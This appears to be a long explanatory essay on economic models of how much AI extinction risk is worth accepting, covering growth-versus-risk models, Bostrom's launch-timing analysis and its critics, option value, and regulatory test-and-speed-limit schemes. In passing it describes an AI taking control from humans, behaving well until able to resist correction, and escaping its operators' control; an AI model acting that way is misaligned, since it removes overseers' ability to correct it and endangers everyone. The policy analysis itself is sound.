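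In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that we need to choose among these theories. He regards decision theory as a tool that people may stop using when it produces paradoxes, since they managed without it for most of history. Ikefuji and colleagues take a similar view of utility functions, which they think can work well for ordinary levels of consumption and badly near zero. Setting such tools aside is sensible when a risk is 10^−20, but it leaves a government without a method when the stakes are huge and the probability is not small.

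### If the risk is 1 percent or more

A 1 percent risk of extinction from AI is a million trillion times larger than the 10^−20 asteroid risk. No sensible threshold for ignoring small probabilities would exclude it, and bounded utility gives it great weight. If each life is valued at $10 million, 1 percent is 80 times the probability needed to justify spending $10 trillion to deflect the asteroid. Even the 0.12 percent estimate from the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project is almost ten times that probability. Reckless and timid theories therefore both imply that a risk of this size deserves a very large effort, and someone who believes the estimate can make the case for caution without choosing between them.

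They disagree again when a policy changes the probability only slightly. A reckless theory multiplies even a small change by the value of the far future, so if that value is large enough, the theory can justify an enormous sacrifice to lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.9999999 percent.

How strict a stop should be also depends on whether disutility is bounded. Unbounded disutility favored banning even the 16 chips that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an owner keep, if the ban lowered the probability of extinction by one in a trillion. If extinction is instead valued as a loss of $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, that reduction is worth $80,000, which is less than the chips cost.

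## How much AI risk is worth running once the loss is finite?

Even if the loss from extinction is finite, removing the risk can be worth a large share of consumption. With η = 2 and λ = 100, the earlier formula for willingness to pay, qλ/(1 + qλ), gives 50 percent of consumption for removing a 1 percent risk of extinction and 91 percent for removing a 10 percent risk, without requiring a fat tail.

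Since λ compares a whole life with one year's spending, these are shares of a single year's consumption. If people gave up the same share every year, the ratio to use would be the value of one year of life to one year's consumption, which is about 6 in the United States. Replacing 100 with 6 in the formula gives 6 percent a year for the smaller risk and 38 percent for the larger one. Both are still far more than any country spends on AI safety.

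But the formula calculates how much removing a risk is worth. It doesn't show that stopping AI development would remove the risk, and it leaves out what people would lose if advanced AI never arrived. Several recent models are meant to count both the risks and the benefits.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI that speeds up growth for as long as it runs but might kill everyone in any given year.

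1. After T years, consumption has grown from 1 to c = e^(gT), where g is the growth rate. Humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly hazard.
2. If death has a utility of zero, expected welfare is proportional to e^(−δT) × u(c). The size of the population and the discount rate multiply everything equally, so they drop out.
3. One more year adds g × c × u′(c) to the welfare of survivors and costs δ × u(c) in expected lives.
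4. People should therefore switch the AI off when the two are equal, which happens when u(c)/(c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left-hand side of the last equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets it at 6 today, because Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the hazard is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at 10 times their annual consumption.

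How soon that happens depends on η. At η = 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, which rises very slowly with consumption, c. At η = 2, it is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent.

| η | Consumption at switch-off (today = 1) | Years of running | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

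If the hazard is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody should switch the AI on at any of the three values of η. At η = 1, doubling the hazard cuts the acceptable total risk from one in three to zero. Jones says that both hazards are made up, and nobody could use a survey to tell 1 percent a year from 2.

The acceptable risk also differs between rich and poor people. With η = 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption. At a hazard of 2 percent, that person would run the AI for about five years and accept a 10 percent risk of extinction, while the average American would accept none. Most people in the world consume less than half the US average. A calculation based on American safety spending therefore probably overstates humanity's caution, at least if AI would raise poor people's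 incomes in the same proportion as rich people's.

### Why infinite wealth is worth so little

Jones also considers a single gamble in which introducing AI either kills everyone at once or permanently changes the economy. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting, including in the extreme case where AI makes consumption infinite overnight.

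| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When η is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain death is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing. At η = 2, infinite consumption justifies barely more risk than 10 percent growth does, because present consumption already has a utility of 6 and infinite consumption has a utility of only 7. Ordinary growth would supply half of that difference anyway, once we discount the future, so the gain is one fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1 percent.

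The value of longer lives has no such ceiling. In this model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and a year of life saved from heart disease is worth as much as a year saved from AI. The lower death rate alone makes the future worth a third more, enough to offset a 25 percent risk of extinction. Adding the economic gain raises the acceptable risk to 29 percent at η = 2.

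The η = 2 planner would accept AI at both the 5 percent median and the 16 percent mean risk from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but would reject it without the medical benefit, narrowly at 5 percent and firmly at 16 percent. So the case against AI depends heavily on whether people can get longer lives some other way. If medical research with existing AI would halve the death rate anyway, the highest risk the planner would accept to develop more powerful systems falls back to about 4 percent.

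Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings no medical benefit, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction destroys an unlimited future while even infinite consumption adds a limited amount to each year of it. If AI halves the death rate, a very low discount rate raises the acceptable risk instead, because so many future people would live longer. In one case, Jones finds that it rises from 30 to 91 percent for infinite consumption at η = 2.

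The 91 percent figure depends heavily on comparing AI now with no AI ever, in which case everyone born over the following thousands of years dies earlier than they could have. If people would learn how to live to 200 within a century or two anyway, refusing AI today deprives only the generations in between of those longer lives. Someone who cares equally about all generations should then be very reluctant to put the later ones at risk.

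Jones also acknowledges that the model treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. He notes that it leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until the risk is lower.

### Adding a pause

In a post on *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the economist Tom Houlden (2024) added some of what the paper's model leaves out, starting with economic growth of 2 percent a year while the AI is off. This makes running the AI less attractive, because it adds less to growth and because extinction would also destroy the growth that was coming anyway. In the case most affected, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. The change matters much less when the economy grows by 30 percent a year with the AI on.

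Houlden then considered a six-month pause that lowers the yearly hazard from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent, assuming AI growth of 30 percent. The pause raises welfare only when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, and in other cases it lowers it by up to about 0.4 percent.

The less cautious planner gains more from a pause because it would run the AI for longer. By Jones's rule, a planner with η = 1 would run this AI for 80 years and face a 55 percent risk of extinction, so a slightly safer system saves many expected lives. A planner with η = 2 would switch it off after five years and face a 5 percent risk, so cutting that risk by a tenth removes only half a percentage point. This calculation understates the benefit of a pause for a government that could not count on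 switching the AI off.

Finally, Houlden let the planner choose how long to pause, with the hazard falling by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. In the original results, a pause was optimal only when safety improved quickly and either η or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, he reported that the code had found local instead of global optima, and that a pause was optimal in more cases once this was corrected. The post still shows the old table, which understates how often a pause is optimal in the model.

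### Spending on safety

In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones takes it for granted that people will develop AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If s is the share of income spent, the best choice satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Cautious guesses are 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 percent for the risk and 180 years of consumption for the value of a life. Their product, the right-hand side of the equation, is 1.8 percent.

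The full model gives much larger figures. It starts with a 1 percent risk of extinction at the end of ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The other assumptions are that η is 2 and that people care only about themselves.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
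| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3 percent. Much of the case for safety spending doesn't depend on longtermism, but counting even one future generation the size of the present population almost doubles the baseline figure.

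Nobody has measured how effective safety spending is, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. But in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and everything else stays at its baseline value.

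Jones's two papers together let us compare managed deployment with a permanent stop. The baseline spending leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. In the earlier model, with the same η, a risk of up to 4.9 percent is worth taking in return for 10 percent growth. On these numbers, people should spend heavily on safety and then go ahead with deployment. The conclusion reverses if the initial risk is 16 percent and spending can remove only half of it, unless AI also lengthens lives.

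### A threshold of 0.28 percent

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious result. They compare a world in which humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI takes over and growth is much faster. Their preferred case has η = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 percent and AI growth of 30 percent a year. The takeover is then better than no AI only under strict conditions:

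- If extinction is certain to follow eventually, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If AI might kill everyone at the moment of takeover, the chance must be below 0.28 percent.
- If there is a 0.003 percent chance of immediate extinction, and AI that starts out friendly might turn deadly after 50 years, the chance of the later disaster must be below 1.2 percent.
- If the yearly hazard rises in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, no AI is always better.

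The second condition seems to strongly support a stop, since even many skeptics put the risk near or above 0.28 percent. That threshold is much lower than Jones's even though the promised growth is three times as fast and η is lower, and the reason isn't immediately obvious.

The value placed on life explains this. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of life to zero at a minimum level of consumption, which they call subsistence. Their results for η = 1, 1.5 and 2 all imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, roughly the figure we get if we measure US consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year. At η = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. The last column below uses Jones's value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

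| η | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Published threshold | Threshold if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

People don't behave as if a year of their life were worth 430 years of consumption, or about $20 million. A higher value might be right for the end of civilization, as Weitzman thought, but Growiec and Prettner's figure results from where they set zero on the utility scale. The 0.28 percent threshold is therefore weak evidence for a stop. But even a threshold of 8 or 16 percent would rule out AI for anyone who accepts the higher expert estimates of the risk.

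Their estimates of willingness to pay are more robust because they use η = 1, where the scale matters less. Growiec and Prettner find that if people cannot halt AI, they should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80 percent. The sacrifice is less severe than it sounds because, in an economy that grows by 30 percent a year, people who kept only an eighth of their consumption would return to today's level in about seven years.

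### Treating AI as risky surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction, argues in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive should accept a high risk from superintelligence because they will die without it. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease.

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of death would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

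(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to the present 40, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent threshold also assumes that a year of life in the 31st century counts as much as one lived next year. Bostrom considers discounting at 3 percent a year, which lowers the threshold to 44 percent by his formulas. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the threshold would rise to 72 percent.

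A government need not choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk falls. Waiting costs the lives of people who die in the meantime, but makes the launch safer for those who remain. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

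p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at p₀, the best delay is therefore

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero when this is negative. The table applies the formula without discounting.

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
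| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

Delays tend to be longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research removes 90 percent of the remaining risk each year, a short wait is enough. If it removes only 1 percent, 2.5 percent of the population dies during each year of waiting while the risk barely falls, so people should launch at once unless the risk is extreme. At rates in between, each year of research lowers the risk enough to justify waiting, and this stays true for many years. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best plan is to wait nine years and then launch at a risk of about 19 percent.

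Bostrom doubts that safety improves at a constant rate. He argues that researchers can learn most once they have the actual system to study, and that the gains shrink as they solve the easier problems. In that version of the model, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that real pauses could backfire in many ways, and that the analysis does not by itself support any policy.

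### Future people, distribution and consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. His sharpest complaint, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that the paper ignores everyone not yet born, even though Bostrom's earlier work had helped establish the view that the far future matters enormously.

Bostrom openly limits the paper to existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He has since told critics that he doesn't endorse this view all things considered, but thinks it deserves consideration alongside others. He also points out that governments give little weight to people in the distant future, or even to foreigners. His critics answer that giving future people little weight is very different from giving them none.

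In Bostrom's own model, a modest concern for the future removes two-thirds of the danger when the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who might come after them, they could wait almost 20 years before launching instead of nine. The risk at launch would then be about 6 percent instead of 19, though even these people would launch eventually.

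Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that most would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life. This is a guess, but the model doesn't account for people who would refuse, or for people who want their grandchildren to inherit a world they would recognize. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, though only those already alive. He thinks it roughly cancels out, because the old want more time for their grandchildren while the young want a cure in time for their grandparents.

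People also differ in how long they can wait. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain, so favoring the worst off would mean launching sooner. But the model assumes that everyone shares the benefits of success. It also defines risk more generally as the expected share of the population that dies. On that definition, a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the remaining 3 percent 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42, though few people would call it a success. Bostrom says that who gains most from AI is outside the paper's scope. That is fair for a study of timing, but it makes the 97 percent threshold a poor guide for a government.

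The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A patient chooses an operation, whereas a company or government that launched superintelligence would choose for everybody. Häggström thinks that requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Bostrom's general defense is that his paper recommends no policy, but that doesn't address the issue.

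A majority vote would not be fair to everyone either. The very old and the gravely ill are always a minority, and a majority that voted to wait would be giving up other people's chance of a cure. Bostrom similarly worries that the people who control deployment will always be healthy enough to prefer another few decades of delay. A permanent stop therefore needs consent as much as a launch does, although the people it harms would die as they would have without AI, whereas a failed launch would kill people who had decades left.

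### Why the answers differ

These models give acceptable risks from 0.28 to 97 percent. The figures are levels of risk worth accepting, not estimates of how dangerous AI is, so the range doesn't reflect disagreement about the danger.

| Model | What AI offers | How the model values life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner, η = 1.5 | Growth of 30% instead of 1.75% | A year is worth 430 years of consumption | 0.28% |
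| Jones, η = 2 | Growth of 10% instead of 2% | A year is worth 6 years of consumption | 4.9% |
| Jones, η = 2, with longer lives | The same growth and half the death rate | A year is worth 6 years of consumption | 29% |
| Bostrom, 3% discounting | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | Later years count for less | 44% |
| Bostrom, no discounting | 1,400 years of life instead of 40 | All years count equally | 97% |

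Most of the spread in acceptable risk comes from whether AI is assumed to bring wealth or longer lives. With η above 1, extra wealth soon adds little, so people who are comfortable should risk little for it. Extra years of life keep much more of their value. In Bostrom's simplest model, a risk of up to 50 percent would be worth taking even if a 1,400-year life were only twice as good as a 40-year one. If superintelligence made lives neither longer nor better, no risk would be worth taking. Someone who wants to stop AI at a risk of 10 percent therefore has to argue that it won't extend lives much, that people can get longer lives more safely, or that future generations matter more than the years the living would gain.

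The thresholds in the table also compare launching AI now with never launching it. If the risk is above the threshold, never launching is better than launching today, but launching later could still be better than either. In Bostrom's timing model, if the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best choice is to wait 15 years. If the risk never falls, launching at once is slightly better than never launching at 95 percent, but worse at 98 percent.

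## How does the chance to learn change the case for waiting?

In Bostrom's timing model, waiting helps because safety research makes AI less dangerous. Waiting could also help people learn whether AI is dangerous at all. The value of a delay would then depend on what people learned during it, and whether they learned it before taking an irreversible step.

### Option value

Economists worked out the basic argument in 1974 for choices such as whether to dam a valley. Suppose a dam is worth 10, and the valley left wild will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with even odds. The wild valley is worth 9 on average, so a planner who has to decide now should build the dam. A planner who can wait until the valley's value becomes clear will build only if it is 0. Waiting yields 10 half the time and 18 the other half, or 14 on average. The extra 4 is the option value of waiting, which is the value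 of keeping a choice open until people know more. The planner should accept a delay if it loses less than 4 in value.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that option value weakens the case for an irreversible project even if the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry similarly found in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages choose irreversible projects too often.

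Option value disappears if nobody will ever learn what the valley is worth. It also disappears if people could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, since building would then leave every choice open.

### When both choices are hard to reverse

Climate policy involves two commitments that are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But nobody can recover the money spent on replacing power stations if warming turns out to be mild, so there is also a reason to spend less until scientists know more.

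Charles Kolstad compared the effects of sunk investment and the lasting stock of carbon dioxide in *Learning and Stock Effects in Environmental Regulation* (1996) and found that the investment mattered more. People can respond to bad news by cutting emissions faster, so the stock limits their choices only if they would later want to emit less than nothing. Alistair Ulph and David Ulph showed in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997) that earlier proofs that learning favors caution rest on conditions that do not generally hold for climate change. Learning does favor lower emissions now if, even without new information, people would want to take carbon back out of the atmosphere but couldn't. Otherwise, the prospect of learning can justify doing less today.

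Irreversibility favors waiting more clearly for AI than for climate change, provided that people learn something while they wait. Once a developer has released a model, other people can copy it, and an AI that had taken control from humans would be unlikely to give it back. A stop seems easier to reverse, because the chips, the code and the research papers would survive it. Some of its harms would still be permanent, including the deaths of people whom better medicine would have saved.

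### How quickly evidence thins a fat tail

Weitzman proved that if utility is unbounded, no finite amount of data makes the price of protection finite. If utility is bounded, the probability in the tail matters, and evidence can reduce that probability quickly.

David Kelly and Zhuo Tan's *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (2015) adds Bayesian learning to a model of the climate and the economy. In the model, people learn the exact value of climate sensitivity slowly but can rule out very high values much sooner. Ordinary temperatures are evidence against those values, because an extremely sensitive climate would probably have produced more unusual ones. A fat tail therefore justifies smaller immediate emissions cuts when people expect to learn than when they don't.

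The two bell curves from the discussion of deep uncertainty show why. One had a standard deviation of 1 and the other had a standard deviation of 3. Each was equally likely to be the right one, so the chance of a result above 6 was just over 1 percent. Suppose we then observe ten results, spread out just as the narrow curve predicts. Those results are about 700 times likelier under the narrow curve than under the wide one, so the probability of the wide curve falls from 50 percent to 0.14 percent. The chance of a result above 6 falls to 0.003 percent, even though none of the ten results was near 6.

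Ordinary results provide evidence about extreme ones only if the same process produces both. That is doubtful for AI, which changes so quickly, and Weitzman gave a reason to doubt it for the climate too. Warming could release methane and carbon dioxide from thawing permafrost, which would cause more warming. A century of mild warming provides little evidence about this feedback, which becomes powerful only at higher temperatures. Weitzman used a rough estimate of the feedback by Torn and Harte to adjust the estimates from climate studies of the time. A 5 percent chance that climate sensitivity is at least 7°C became a 5 percent chance that it is at least 11.5°C.

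Evidence can also arrive too late, because emissions commit us to warming long before we observe it. In 2009, Weitzman thought greenhouse gases were almost certain to reach twice their preindustrial level within about 40 years, and would plausibly stay well above that level for at least another century. With AI, too, the evidence could come too late if a system behaved well until it had enough power to resist correction.

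### A worked example

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous. Building it yields 10 if it is safe and −200 if it is dangerous. Each period of delay multiplies later gains by 0.9, and never building AI yields 0.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 |
| Wait one period, if time alone reveals the danger | 0.9 × (0.9 × 10) = 8.1 |
| Wait one period, if time reveals nothing | 0 |
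| Run a limited trial that reveals the danger | 8.1 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 200 = 7.1 |

If people learn whether AI is dangerous just by waiting, they build it only if it is safe, so they have a 90 percent chance of receiving 10, one period late. If they learn nothing by waiting, they face the same bad gamble a period later and turn it down again. The trial gives them the same information as waiting does in the first case, but if AI is dangerous, there is a 5 percent chance that the trial itself causes the catastrophe. This risk lowers the expected payoff by 1.

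The trial is better than waiting without learning anything if its value is above zero. If q is the chance that a dangerous AI causes a catastrophe during the trial, this requires 8.1 − 20q > 0, so q must be below 40.5 percent. AI is dangerous in only one case in ten, so the overall chance of catastrophe at that threshold is about 4 percent.

Few tests reveal every danger. Suppose that if AI is dangerous, the wait fails to show it with probability m, and people build AI whenever they see no sign of danger. The wait is then worth

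0.9 × (9 − 20m).

This value is 6.3 if people miss the danger 10 percent of the time and 2.7 if they miss it 30 percent of the time. It falls to zero at 45 percent, and anyone who expects to miss the danger more often than that should not build. The wait is better than the fully informative trial only if people would miss the danger less than 5.6 percent of the time.

All these figures depend on the ratio of the loss to the gain. In the example, the loss is 20 times the gain, close to the ratio implied by Jones's threshold of 4.9 percent for a society with η = 2 and AI growth of 10 percent. The 0.28 percent threshold in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case implies a ratio of about 356. The table varies this ratio and keeps the rest of the example the same.

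| Loss, as a multiple of the gain | Chance of detecting danger that would justify building afterwards | Highest acceptable q in a trial that reveals the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | 40.5% |
| 356 | 97.5% | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 99.991% | 0.008% |

As the loss grows without limit, the required chance of detection approaches 100 percent and the acceptable risk in a trial approaches zero. Someone who thinks the loss would be infinite therefore can't defend a pause as a chance to gather evidence, because no realistic amount of evidence would justify resuming development.

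### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a society that learns about a new technology simply as time passes. The economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors cannot switch back.

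Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman put the probability at 20 percent and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. After t years without one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is still to come as

0.2e^(−t/20) / (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8).

This is 8.4 percent after 20 years, 3.3 percent after 40 and 1.2 percent after 60. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from a disaster that leaves it unable to switch back. Sectors where the technology could do little harm should therefore adopt first, and the most dangerous uses should come last.

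The example assumes that the old technology grows by 2 percent a year, that people discount the future at 4 percent, and that the yearly damage in a sector would be between one and five times what the sector produces with the new technology. It also assumes that half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman find that complete adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Solving their equations for individual sectors gives the following dates.

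| Growth of the new technology | Safest sectors adopt after | Most dangerous sectors adopt after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 43 years |
| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 59 years |

Faster growth makes the technology more attractive in the safest sectors, but it postpones adoption in the most dangerous ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons for the delay. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future a larger part of the technology's total value, so waiting a few years loses a smaller share of that value. When possible damages are small compared with the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

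These results support gradual deployment, with the riskiest uses banned until the evidence improves. Acemoglu and Lensman show that unregulated companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They also prove that a government can always improve on an unregulated market by letting the less harmful sectors choose freely and barring the others from adopting until a set date.

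It is less clear whether the results support a long wait for much more powerful AI. The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, because otherwise its total value would be infinite. So at a discount rate of 4 percent, it cannot describe the growth of 10 or 30 percent a year considered by Jones and by Growiec and Prettner. It also treats people as neutral towards risk and measures a disaster by lost output, not lost lives.

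The most important assumption is that people learn at the same speed however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognize many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for a technology that already exists on a small scale, but harder to believe for a system that nobody has built, because a year without a disaster is not evidence that the system would have been safe.

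### Learning by doing

The economist Joshua Gans thinks this assumption drives the recommendation to delay. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he instead assumes that people discover harms only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. In his model, if AI is harmful and people adopt it in half of its possible uses, they find out half of the time.

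Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. With probability p it is harmful and also does damage of 3 in each period. Gains and losses in the second period count for 0.9 of those in the first. If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile when 1 − 3p is positive, which means when p is below 33 percent. But complete adoption in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then withdraw it, adoption is worthwhile when

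(1 − 3p) + 0.9 × (1 − p) > 0,

which holds for any p below 49 percent. Someone who thinks AI has a 45 percent chance of being harmful should therefore adopt it everywhere in order to find out. (The January 2024 draft misprints the general formulas for this case and the next one. The figures here come from its equations for welfare.)

If people cannot withdraw AI once they have adopted it, the effect of learning depends on how optimistic they were.

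| Probability of harm | Best adoption if nobody can learn | Best first-period adoption if use reveals harm but nobody can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | none | 46% |

Optimists hold back because they might regret an irreversible step. Pessimists who would otherwise refuse AI adopt some of it because good news would let them adopt the rest. Gans also considers "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without releasing anything, as they do with many drugs. Nobody would then need to adopt AI just to learn about it. But he doubts that laboratories can reveal every harm. A social media algorithm may look innocuous in a short test and still change how people behave once millions of them use it.

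His argument is convincing for the harms he mainly has in mind, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. It is much weaker for extinction, since nobody would survive the first period to apply the lesson in the second. Even for reversible harms, the case for learning through full adoption weakens as the damage grows. When the damage is 20 instead of 3, learning raises the highest acceptable probability of harm only from 5 percent to 9 percent.

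A small test may reveal almost as much as full adoption. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that the first few users provide the most information per person. With one plausible set of numbers, a test on a million people would certainly reveal the harm, a test on 250,000 would reveal it half the time, and a test on 10,000 a tenth of the time. Under this assumption, a system whose risks are too uncertain for full release is always worth testing on at least a few people.

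Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and that a regulator can't observe what they believe. This makes taxes a poor remedy. A developer who expects no harm won't be deterred by a tax on the harm that occurs. A tax adjusted to each developer's beliefs would work if the regulator knew those beliefs, but developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy has two stages. The regulator first approves a system or limits it to a test of a set size, then uses the test results to decide whether the developer may release it or must withdraw it.

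They cite a recent example of such a test, Project Glasswing. Under this program, Anthropic gave only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, partly to learn about the risks before a wider release.

In their model, the external harm is proportional to the number of users, so a small test can do only a little damage. This assumption fits a chatbot that misleads people, but not a system that could escape its operators' control, which might cause the same catastrophe with ten users as with ten million. The trial in the worked example therefore has a fixed chance of catastrophe.

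Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a special case by giving the second period of their model no weight, which removes the benefit of learning. Testing then has no value, so the regulator allows the systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected costs and forbids the rest. In Gans's model, people who can't undo a small release can still decide against a larger one, which is enough to make some irreversible experiments worthwhile.

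### A speed limit

Time and use both teach people something, and some dangers may become visible only when a technology has been in wide use for long enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning in one model. A company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, which could mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. A regulator can tax the company or cap what it does. The main assumptions are:

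- The technology is either good or bad. Society gains from more of it if it is good and loses from more of it if it is bad.
- Nobody can scale the technology back down.
- The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but the regulator doesn't know how much more.
- The company is at least as willing to gamble as society is, either because it bears less of the harm or because it keeps more of the gains.

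An adaptive speed limit caps how far the company may scale up in each period, and the regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The company pays nothing to scale up to the cap.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this policy.

1. No other policy gives society a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however much it likes to gamble, within the assumptions above.
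2. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace.

The proof of the first theorem starts with the case where the company knows no more than the regulator. No policy can then do better for society than the regulator would by controlling the technology directly, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit never does worse than this. A better-informed company might go more slowly than the limit allows, but since it likes risk at least as much as society does, it would slow down only on news that makes caution good for society too. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to learn it.

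The second theorem matters because companies would otherwise try to influence future rules. If a company knew that the regulator would later relax a cap or change a tax, it might rush ahead or hold back to get better terms. It has less to gain from this if the regulator has no reason to change its policy.

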